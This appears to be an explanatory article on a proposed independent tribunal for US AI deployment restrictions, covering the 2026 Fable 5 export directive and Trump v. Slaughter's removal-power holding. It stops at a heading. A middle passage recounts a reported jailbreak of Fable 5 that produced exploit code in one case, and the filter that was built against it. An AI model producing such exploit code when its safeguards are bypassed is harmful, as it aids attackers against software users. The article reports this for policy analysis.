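# An independent tribunal for AI deployment decisions under US removal-power law

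## What would the tribunal decide, and who decides now?

An independent tribunal for AI deployment decisions is a proposed body of experts that would settle disputes between the US government and the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. The disputes would be about deployment restrictions, which are binding orders that delay, limit or stop a model's release or use. No such tribunal exists. In 2026, the President and officials who answer to him have made the federal decisions of this kind, mostly through private letters, negotiation and requests.

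The legal difficulty is making the tribunal independent. The President can remove most senior federal officials at will, meaning without giving a reason. To make some bodies more independent, Congress has given their members for-cause protection, which allows the President to dismiss them only for faults stated in the statute, such as neglect of duty. Supporters of the unitary executive object that all executive power belongs to the President, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. It did not decide whether this rule applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and much of the case for a lawful AI tribunal depends on that question.

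### Rules, cases and decisions

When a government controls a technology, somebody has to make the rules, somebody has to bring cases under them, and somebody has to decide those cases. A rule applies generally, and might forbid any developer to sell the public a model that can break into computer systems unless certain safeguards work. An official brings a case by concluding that a particular model breaks the rule and seeking an order against its developer. Whoever decides the case weighs the official's evidence against the developer's and determines whether the order stands. Lawyers call this last step adjudication, which means working out how the law applies to particular parties.

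One agency often does all of this, but under split enforcement, one body brings the case and a separate body decides it. In US workplace safety, for example, the Labor Department cites employers and a separate commission hears their objections. The tribunal would be the deciding body in a similar arrangement for AI.

The tribunal would review orders of varying severity. Officials might delay a model's general release, limit access to a list of approved customers, or make a developer withdraw a model already in use. The government obtained all three results in the summer of 2026, though not always through a binding order.

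### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The concern behind the order was hacking. In April the developer Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws.

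Section 3 of the order (White House, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation. The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help the government choose those partners.

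Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. In section 3(c), Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), a standard proviso, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot rely on the order to challenge the result.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

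On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

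Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It is doubtful that typing a prompt into a model from abroad involves any "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judged the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain" because a user never receives the model's code or its weights,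 the numbers that make it work. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific reasons in the letter. The public learned its wording only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, members of the House asked Commerce to explain its actions. Their letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), had to rely on "publicly available accounts" of what the department had done.

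Administration officials did explain the decision, first to reporters and later to Congress. One told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" the model, or got round its safeguards; that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success; and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. At a House hearing in July, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would not confirm the complaint and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the evaluation was done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the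 Commerce Department's testing office for AI. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter before it went out, because letters of this type do not require such a review.

Anthropic disputed the substance, describing the bypass as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said a user had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, already known ones. Later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers and disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which weakens its first account. But it found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These findings deserve some discount because Anthropic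 was testing its own product during a commercial emergency. Still, they are specific enough for anyone with access to the Amazon report to repeat the tests, whereas the public knows the government's technical argument mainly through officials' remarks.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations on an attached list and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 under the full restriction. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and,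 by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Lutnick, quoted by Fortune (2026), said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. His letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, tied the release to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

A tribunal hearing this case would have had to decide whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other public models did not and, if so, whether the danger was large enough to justify taking a product away from, on Anthropic's figure, hundreds of millions of people. It would also have had to decide whether a narrower order could have dealt with the danger, for example one that left Fable 5 running while Anthropic built the filter. Much of this is testable within days. The harder problem is that nobody had written down the standard the answers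 should meet. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), complained that not even the administration knew which safety practices would satisfy it. Anthropic has since proposed grading a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, across how many tasks, how easily an attacker can turn it into a weapon and how easily one can find it. Without a rule like this, a separate tribunal couldn't do much with a case, because it would be inventing the rule as it went.

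### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the same day Lutnick partly freed Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, collects the company's statements, including a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had given what Axios called the green light for general release.

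Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the White House denied having approved or disapproved anything. Altman called the process "very productive". The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, considers the arrangement voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, had already called it a de facto licensing regime. The best evidence for their reading comes from the administration. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

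Formally, though, nobody ordered OpenAI to do anything, so GPT-5.6 was never under a deployment restriction in the strict sense. A tribunal that could hear only challenges to binding orders would not have heard the case, because a developer that agrees to a request has no order to appeal.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, briefed a handful of large companies on it at the White House on 4 August, and declined to publish it. The threshold for covered models is classified. The framework is not, but an official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

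Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the document defines neither condition clearly. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review by a mixed group of administration officials, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the developer's own employees have only limited access to the model. The framework expressly does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, after their release. This exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although, as a lobbyist pointed out to Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), a scheme that relies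 on cooperation would not have reached them anyway.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook only companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Two months later, in October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the rulebook covers and who has been allowed to see it.

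### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies, and six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to run strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. The text leaves room to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

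The auditors in the accord resemble third-party verifiers, private organisations that test models or audit developers under a public scheme, except that no law or agency sets the auditors' duties. None of the steps gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a release.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the force's members. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump said it would coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, but did not mention rulings on particular models.

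As of December 2026, restrictions on frontier models still depend on export-control law, which a Cabinet secretary applies, and on requests that developers have good reason to accept. Bills to replace this arrangement are before Congress.

### Four tests for a deciding body

Any body that might take over the decision, whether a court, a board or an office in the Commerce Department, needs independence, technical competence, transparency and judicial review.

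A tribunal's independence depends on who appoints its members, how long they serve, who can remove them and on what grounds, and who controls its budget. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who need Senate confirmation and answer to the President, from inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. Judges of Article III courts, named after the part of the Constitution that creates the federal judiciary, hold office during good behaviour, in practice for life. Congress has also created non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. Lutnick, who imposed and later lifted the June order, serves at the President's pleasure.

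A tribunal's technical competence depends partly on its members and partly on their advisers, but members can be free to ignore even excellent advisers. CAISI supplied the expertise in June. Its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan.

Transparency covers hearings, published reasons and a record that others can check. Some evidence may have to stay secret, since describing a working jailbreak in public would teach people to use it, so a useful comparison is how much each body still discloses in such cases. The June order was issued without a hearing or stated reasons, and became public through a leak.

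Judicial review can differ in which court may overturn the decision and how strictly that court examines it. Review can range from considering the whole question afresh to checking only whether the decision was reasonable. Which court and which standard apply depends in part on whether the dispute counts as one of public rights, meaning matters between the government and private parties that Congress may assign to a body other than an Article III court. Speed matters too. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, so a court would have had one week to stop the order while it was in force.

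## Why keep the decision away from the President, and why not?

Lutnick imposed the June order and lifted it 18 days later without having to persuade anyone outside the administration. Supporters of a tribunal think that is the flaw in the system, while opponents think it is how executive power ought to work. Americans have had much the same argument for over a century about independent agencies, the federal bodies that Congress partly insulated from the President, usually by giving them boards whose members serve fixed terms. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

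### The case for insulation

Only a few companies build frontier models, and they compete for the same customers, so an order that takes one model off the market helps the other developers. An official who answers to the President could use such orders to punish a critic or help a friend. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after the June episode that the White House needs only some legal tool, such as export controls or a supply-chain risk designation, to retaliate against an AI company whenever it wishes. Cato thinks the risk is especially high because people use models to create speech. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) worries that campaign contributions or personal favours could sway a president. Neither source proves that favouritism or spite lay behind the June order, but without stated reasons, outsiders couldn't rule them out.

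A tribunal would remove only part of this danger. Under split enforcement, the President's officials would still choose which cases to bring. The tribunal could strike down a spiteful order against one developer, but it could do nothing if officials chose not to act against another.

Cato also criticises the lack of a published standard, but insulating the decision from the President is a weak remedy for that. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to publish a standard and explain each decision under it, and the Secretary could comply while remaining removable by the President at will. Independence matters more when someone later has to decide whether the department followed its own standard, because the department has an interest in finding that it did.

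Mukunda thinks an expert body outside politics could win public confidence in AI regulation, and that the industry has no long-term future without it. Mukunda cites a Pew survey in which about 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The argument may be right, but Pew's respondents were judging the government as a whole, so the survey doesn't show that they would trust a board more because the President couldn't fire its members. Protecting the members' jobs also wouldn't protect their staff. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a policy that lets the administration reclassify 50,000 career civil servants and strip their protections against dismissal. If the policy survives in court, Mukunda warns, an analyst who finds a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for it.

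Another reason to keep the decision away from the President is consistency between administrations. Developers plan years ahead, and Mukunda argues that they can work around a rule they dislike more easily than around one that changes every four years. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) explains that Congress had this in mind in 1914, when it gave the FTC five commissioners with staggered terms and capped the number from any one party. As an early sign of what losing that insulation means, Branch points to a statement the FTC released in the days after the ruling, suggesting that federal consumer law could override certain state AI laws, which matched the administration's agenda. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Trump had fired the commission's two remaining Democrats in March 2025, and Republican commissioners might well have issued the same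 statement with full job protection.

The better evidence on stability favours the sceptics. For *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) surveyed 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives across the government in 2014 and 2020. In 2020 they asked how much each agency's agenda had changed after the election, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.95 for executive agencies, which answer directly to the President, and 1.67 for the major independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Smaller independent agencies changed clearly less, averaging 1.23. Devins and Lewis attribute most of the variation to subject matter. Agencies dealing with job discrimination or internet regulation changed a lot, while transport accident investigators changed little. A tribunal that decides whether a safeguard works might resemble the accident investigators, at least until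 the parties start to disagree about AI as they do about discrimination.

### The case for presidential control

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts relies heavily on the idea that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". A tribunal member whom nobody elected and the President can't dismiss isn't accountable to voters in this way, even though voters might want to punish a mistaken decision to release a dangerous model.

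But voters can only assign blame if they know what happened. The President had full control over the officials involved last summer, and the public still had to piece together their decisions from leaks and press reports. There is also a democratic case for independence. According to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent treats the bipartisan commission as Congress's considered judgment about which decisions belong outside partisan control, and voters elect Congress too. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority about removal, worried that the ruling gives the President the agencies' vast powers to make rules and decide cases, powers Gorsuch thinks should shrink.

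Speed is a more practical objection. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that good government needs "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", which a committee lacks. Lutnick acted within three days in June. A board might not have had enough members to vote. Devins and Lewis describe how presidents and senators have left independent agencies without a quorum by refusing to nominate or confirm anyone. The obvious answer is to let officials issue a short emergency order and have the tribunal review it within days. The need for speed is a reason to let the Secretary act first, but not a reason to let the Secretary also judge whether the order was right.

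Intelligence is harder to replace, because the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies hold much of what the government knows about how attackers might use a model, and an outside body depends on them to share it. In 2014 Devins and Lewis asked federal executives how much influence various agencies had on decisions that involved several agencies. On a scale centred near zero, executive agencies averaged 0.18 and independent ones −0.80. The Federal Reserve was the only independent agency to beat the executive average, and the most influential agencies included the Pentagon, the CIA and others that hold secrets. But the question was about bargaining between agencies, which a tribunal would not have to do. If its members could see classified evidence, as the members of some existing bodies do, they could refuse to uphold any restriction that officials declined to support with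 evidence.

Some opponents expect the industry to capture the tribunal, meaning that its members would come to serve the companies they judge. The fear is reasonable, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. Datla and Revesz (2013) recount in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* that by the 1960s independent agencies clearly suffered from capture and poor decisions, as executive agencies did, and that reformers proposed more presidential influence as the cure. But presidential control doesn't prevent capture either. Mukunda gives the example of Boeing, which lobbied for lighter oversight from the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department, before two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people.

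Roberts's last argument, quoting an earlier opinion, is that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics". He then quotes Elena Kagan's 2001 article "Presidential Administration", written when she was a professor, which argued that successful insulation "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities". An official without the President's backing has less protection against pressure from a committee chair. Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. Her positions are consistent, since one can expect insulation to strengthen Congress and still think the Constitution permits it.

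Devins and Lewis collected data that bear directly on her prediction. They asked executives to rate how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal).

| Average reported influence | Executive agencies, 2014 | Independent agencies, 2014 | Executive agencies, 2020 | Independent agencies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2.93 | 1.82 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
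| Congressional committees | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.66 |

Congress has more influence than the White House inside independent agencies, as Roberts would expect. But executives there reported slightly less congressional influence than executives elsewhere did. Insulation seems to have weakened the President without making Congress stronger in absolute terms. The table records perceptions, and officials may not notice pressure exerted through the choice of their agency's leaders, so it is only decent evidence against "subservience" to Congress.

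### The objection to any gatekeeper

Cato's other complaint is that any power to decide when a model is safe enough to release is likely to bring capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty, whichever agency holds it. It compares this power to the Food and Drug Administration's, which it says could be used to impose extra reviews on a drug for political reasons. Cato is not calling for independent regulators, and it welcomed *Slaughter* the day after the ruling (Cato Institute, 2026).

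The best reply comes from Cato's own analysis, which concludes that last summer's informal process was worse than formal licensing because the FDA at least works within a statute, decides on technical grounds, and must give public reasons that companies can contest. Cato wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits and checks on the regulators. A tribunal that only reviews restrictions would be one such check, and it would never have to approve a model before release.

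A libertarian could still answer that the tribunal would make restrictions seem more legitimate. Officials who now hesitate to rely on a doubtful legal theory under export-control law might issue orders more freely if an expert panel could approve them. That risk would depend more on how narrowly Congress wrote the underlying power than on the tribunal's independence.

### Do independent agencies behave differently?

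Both sides in *Slaughter* assume that job protection changes what officials do. Researchers have had trouble showing it, partly because "independent agency" turns out to be a loose category. Datla and Revesz examined the founding statutes of independent and executive agencies for seven features:

- protection from removal
- fixed terms
- a board of several members
- a rule on party balance
- power to conduct their own lawsuits
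- freedom to send budgets and testimony to Congress without White House clearance
- power to decide cases

Datla and Revesz found no feature that all the supposedly independent agencies shared, and concluded that agencies lie along a spectrum. The statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission, for example, didn't contain for-cause protection, while the Social Security Administration's did.

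Daniel Ho studied votes at nine independent agencies and found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted their vote, even after accounting for the party of the president who appointed them. So a rule reserving seats for the other party probably does change decisions, but other researchers found that such seats stay empty longer.

Devins and Lewis tested whether insulation from the President attracts expertise. They collected 15,163 ratings from executives, who judged the workforces of other agencies they dealt with rather than their own. Independent agencies scored lower than executive ones in 2014, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in 2020. Some large independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, scored well, but small ones lowered the 2014 average. Small agencies also reported the least help from the White House in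 getting what they needed to do their work. These findings are a bad sign for an AI tribunal, which would be small. The smaller agencies surveyed include the workplace-safety commission, the closest existing model for split enforcement.

Devins and Lewis recommend that Congress stop using the independent design for new programmes, but their data don't quite support so firm a conclusion. Only 24% of the executives they contacted took part in 2014, and 11% in 2020. More importantly, Congress didn't choose at random which agencies to make independent, so a weak independent agency might have been just as weak inside a department.

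*Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) avoids that problem. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a five-member body that oversees company auditors and whose members the SEC appoints. The paper compares the board with seven agencies whose protections survived, using 141 terms of office between 2002 and 2023. It measures how often members left before their terms ended, and uses the other agencies to estimate what would have happened at the board without the ruling.

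The ruling made no difference to early departures for eight years, but from June 2018 to March 2023 it raised the risk that a board member would leave early by 373%. Much of that increase came from one episode in 2021, when Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders urged the SEC to replace the board, complaining that enforcement actions had fallen by 63% under its chairman. The SEC, which by then had a Democratic majority, fired him and announced that it would replace the other members.

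Jones and colleagues infer that job protection has no effect while both parties want a body left alone, and begins to matter when one of them no longer does. The pattern fits, but the evidence is thin. All five members left between November 2020 and March 2023, and if those departures resulted from a single decision by one new majority, the statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. Departures are also weak evidence of whether the members who stayed decided cases differently. Across the whole period after 2010, the estimated effect was not statistically significant.

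The paper concludes that protection from removal is either unnecessary or a shield for one party's advantage. That argument is more convincing for a board that sets policy than for one that decides cases. When a developer challenges an order, the government is one side in the dispute, and the reason to stop it from firing the judge is the same whichever party holds the White House.

### Independence from whom?

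The audit board's history shows that independence from whoever can fire an official is different from independence from industry. Losing job protection made the board's members more dependent on the SEC, but it also let the SEC remove a board that critics thought too gentle with audit firms. For-cause protection limits the President, or whoever else holds the power to fire, but it does not prevent industry influence and can protect an official whom industry has already won over.

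Removal protection limits only the President's power to dismiss members. Presidents still choose the members, and Devins and Lewis found that political appointees had as much influence over policy in independent agencies as in executive ones. To keep the tribunal independent of industry, Congress would need other tools, such as banning members from owning shares in developers or taking a job with one soon after a case, and paying them enough to make those bans acceptable. Mukunda puts a researcher's pay at $1.5 million in industry and $150,000 in government. The *Slaughter* ruling doesn't prevent Congress from using any of these tools.

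Congress's influence comes mostly through funding, and reducing it tends to increase someone else's. Datla and Revesz note that an agency that sends its budget straight to Congress avoids White House edits but may lose the President's support for its funding. One study they cite found that independent regulators' budgets grew by an average of 5% from 1970 to 1976, compared with 12% for regulators under presidential control. Congress could instead fund the tribunal through fees on developers, which would avoid the annual appropriations fight but make the tribunal depend on the companies whose cases it decides.

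## What did the Supreme Court decide about removing officials in 2026?

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom President Trump had tried to fire. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, by six votes to three, that he could dismiss a member of the FTC at will. In *Trump v. Cook* five of the nine justices refused to let him remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both opinions. An AI commission of the usual design would look much more like the FTC than like the Federal Reserve, so its members would probably lose their protection from removal too.

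### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials but, apart from impeachment, none for dismissing them. The leading early case is *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that no President can carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose his subordinates and dismiss those he can no longer be responsible for.

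Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the President lost. William Humphrey was a conservative FTC commissioner who had once described the agency as a "bureaucracy gone insane". Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and fired him in a one-line letter that named none of the faults for which the statute allowed removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They accepted that the President could fire "purely executive" officers, but thought the FTC did a different kind of work. It recommended remedies to courts, wrote reports for Congress, and decided cases in a way they called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Because the FTC, as they described it, used no executive power, Congress could protect its members from removal.

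Within weeks, the House added similar protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied *Humphrey's* broadly to boards with several members. But the justices undermined its premise in cases on other subjects. In 1976 they held that suing people who break the law is the President's job, and in 1983 they held that an agency exercises executive power when it regulates private conduct under powers from Congress.

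*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom Congress had protected from dismissal so that the counsel could investigate crimes by high officials. Seven of the eight justices who took part upheld the protection. They asked whether it stopped the President from doing his own job, rather than sorting the work into categories, and decided that he still had enough control. This test gave Congress a lot of room to protect officials. But in a footnote, the justices conceded that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive.

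The next two cases went against Congress. In both, private parties subject to an agency's powers challenged its structure, though nobody had been fired. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) was about the audit board whose later history Jones and colleagues studied. Only the SEC could remove the board's members, and only for cause, and the justices assumed that the SEC's own commissioners had for-cause protection as well. The President therefore couldn't remove board members himself or freely remove the commissioners who could. The justices struck down this double protection but left single protection alone. In *Seila Law* (2020) they struck down the protection of the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because one person, rather than a board, ran the agency. Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the Bureau into a multimember agency, but six years later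 he held that the FTC's multimember structure did not justify its commissioners' protection.

### The reasoning in Slaughter

Trump told Rebecca Slaughter that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the statute. The lower courts followed *Humphrey's* and ruled for her.

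Roberts begins with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Most states in 1787 had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The Constitutional Convention considered and rejected a similar arrangement for the national government. Roberts concludes that officials below the President use his power, and that he can't be responsible for what they do with it unless he can dismiss them.

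Roberts's main historical evidence comes from 1789, when the First Congress was setting up a foreign affairs department and argued about who could remove its head. Some members thought the Senate had to agree. Others thought Congress could assign the power as it liked. A group led by James Madison held that the power already belonged to the President. The draft bill described the Secretary as "removable by the President", and Madison's side got the phrase deleted because it sounded as if Congress were granting the power. The replacement wording implied that the President already had it. Roberts reads this episode, known as the Decision of 1789, as settling what the Constitution means on removal.

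He then lists what the FTC does today, and finds three executive powers:

- **Binding rules.** The FTC fills in broad statutory phrases such as "unfair or deceptive" practices, and its rules have the force of law.
- **In-house adjudication.** It investigates companies and decides cases against them itself. It can put a company under an order, with penalties for disobedience, before the dispute reaches a court.
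- **Suits in court.** It sues in the name of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. In September 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

One sentence elsewhere in the Supreme Court's opinion matters more for an AI tribunal than the list does. Roberts wrote that when an agency carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, it "exercises executive power—no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". A deployment restriction fits this description because it is an order against a private company under an Act of Congress. A commission also could not argue that it uses only a little executive power, because Roberts rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive.

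Roberts's opinion overruled almost all of *Humphrey's*. Congress may still protect officials from removal at an agency that exercises no executive power, such as one that investigates and reports to help Congress legislate. Roberts thought the 1935 reasoning was poor and inconsistent with later cases, and he noted that judges disagreed about which agencies it covered. The justices had applied it only once, in 1958, to a commission that only decided claims arising from wartime imprisonment. Roberts rejected the objection that Congress had relied on the case for 90 years, saying that Congress can't acquire the President's power by holding on to it for a long time.

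He also set aside the questions of the Federal Reserve and the judges of non-Article III courts such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that part, so five justices rather than six support these reservations.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the choice to Congress and the President. She thought Roberts assumed his conclusion by reading an unlimited power to fire people into the words "executive Power". In eighteenth-century England, Parliament often limited the Crown's power to remove even senior officials. The instruction to "take Care" that the laws are executed imposes a duty and doesn't grant a power. Congress also has to create an office before the President can fill it, and the Senate has to consent to his appointee. Hamilton wrote during the ratification debates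 that the Senate's consent would be necessary to "displace" officers as well as to appoint them.

She disagrees with Roberts most sharply over 1789. She says the House was deciding whether the President needed the Senate's permission to remove officials, and that no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could limit his reasons. She adds that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees, including some who favour strong presidential power. Roberts replies that the two questions are the same, because if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. The congressman who proposed the final wording did say he wanted to establish a reading of the Constitution, which supports Roberts. But the debate that day was about who could remove officials, and nobody had proposed conditions on removal, so concluding that the Constitution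 bans them takes a further step.

Practice since 1887 supports the dissent more clearly. That year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave similar protection to dozens of later bodies, and Sotomayor counts more than a dozen Presidents who vetoed none of those laws. Roberts answered that a law's popularity doesn't make it constitutional, and noted that in 1983 the Court struck down a kind of congressional veto that appeared in nearly 300 provisions.

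He also pressed her side for a limit on Congress's power to restrict removal. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that courts accept any reasonable restriction. On that test, he said, Congress could take over the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor answered that this had not happened in 90 years under *Humphrey's*, and that courts could intervene if Congress stopped the President from carrying out his own constitutional duties in areas like war or foreign affairs. The June order was about foreign access to an AI model with military uses, so even under the dissent's approach the government could have argued that an independent body was interfering with those duties.

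Sotomayor's last objection was that the new rule has no clear limit. If agency adjudication is executive, it isn't obvious why the Tax Court might be exempt. She also feared for the job protection of ordinary civil servants, since they use some executive power.

### Gorsuch's concurrence

Justice Gorsuch agreed that the president could remove Slaughter but thought the majority should have gone further. He traced independent agencies to scholars such as Woodrow Wilson, who in the decades before his presidency wanted government by neutral experts, free from political control and holding every kind of power. Gorsuch doubts that the agencies ever got such experts. Humphrey was a former congressman whose main qualifications, according to Gorsuch, were party loyalty and close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

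Gorsuch worries about the President inheriting the agencies' powers, partly because Congress might not have granted such broad powers if it hadn't trusted the agencies to keep some distance from the White House. He imagines an out-of-favour company that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a hostile rule from another and a prosecution by a third. Congress can't easily take the powers back, because a President who likes them will veto the attempt and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

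So he wants judges to enforce the principle that Congress may not hand over its power to make law, demand clear statutory authority for extraordinary regulation, strike down vague prohibitions, and send disputes over private rights to independent judges and juries. No other justice joined him, but his proposals would affect an AI statute however Congress handled removal. A law that told officials to stop "unsafe" models without defining the word would be an obvious target, even if the President could fire everyone involved.

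### The Federal Reserve exception

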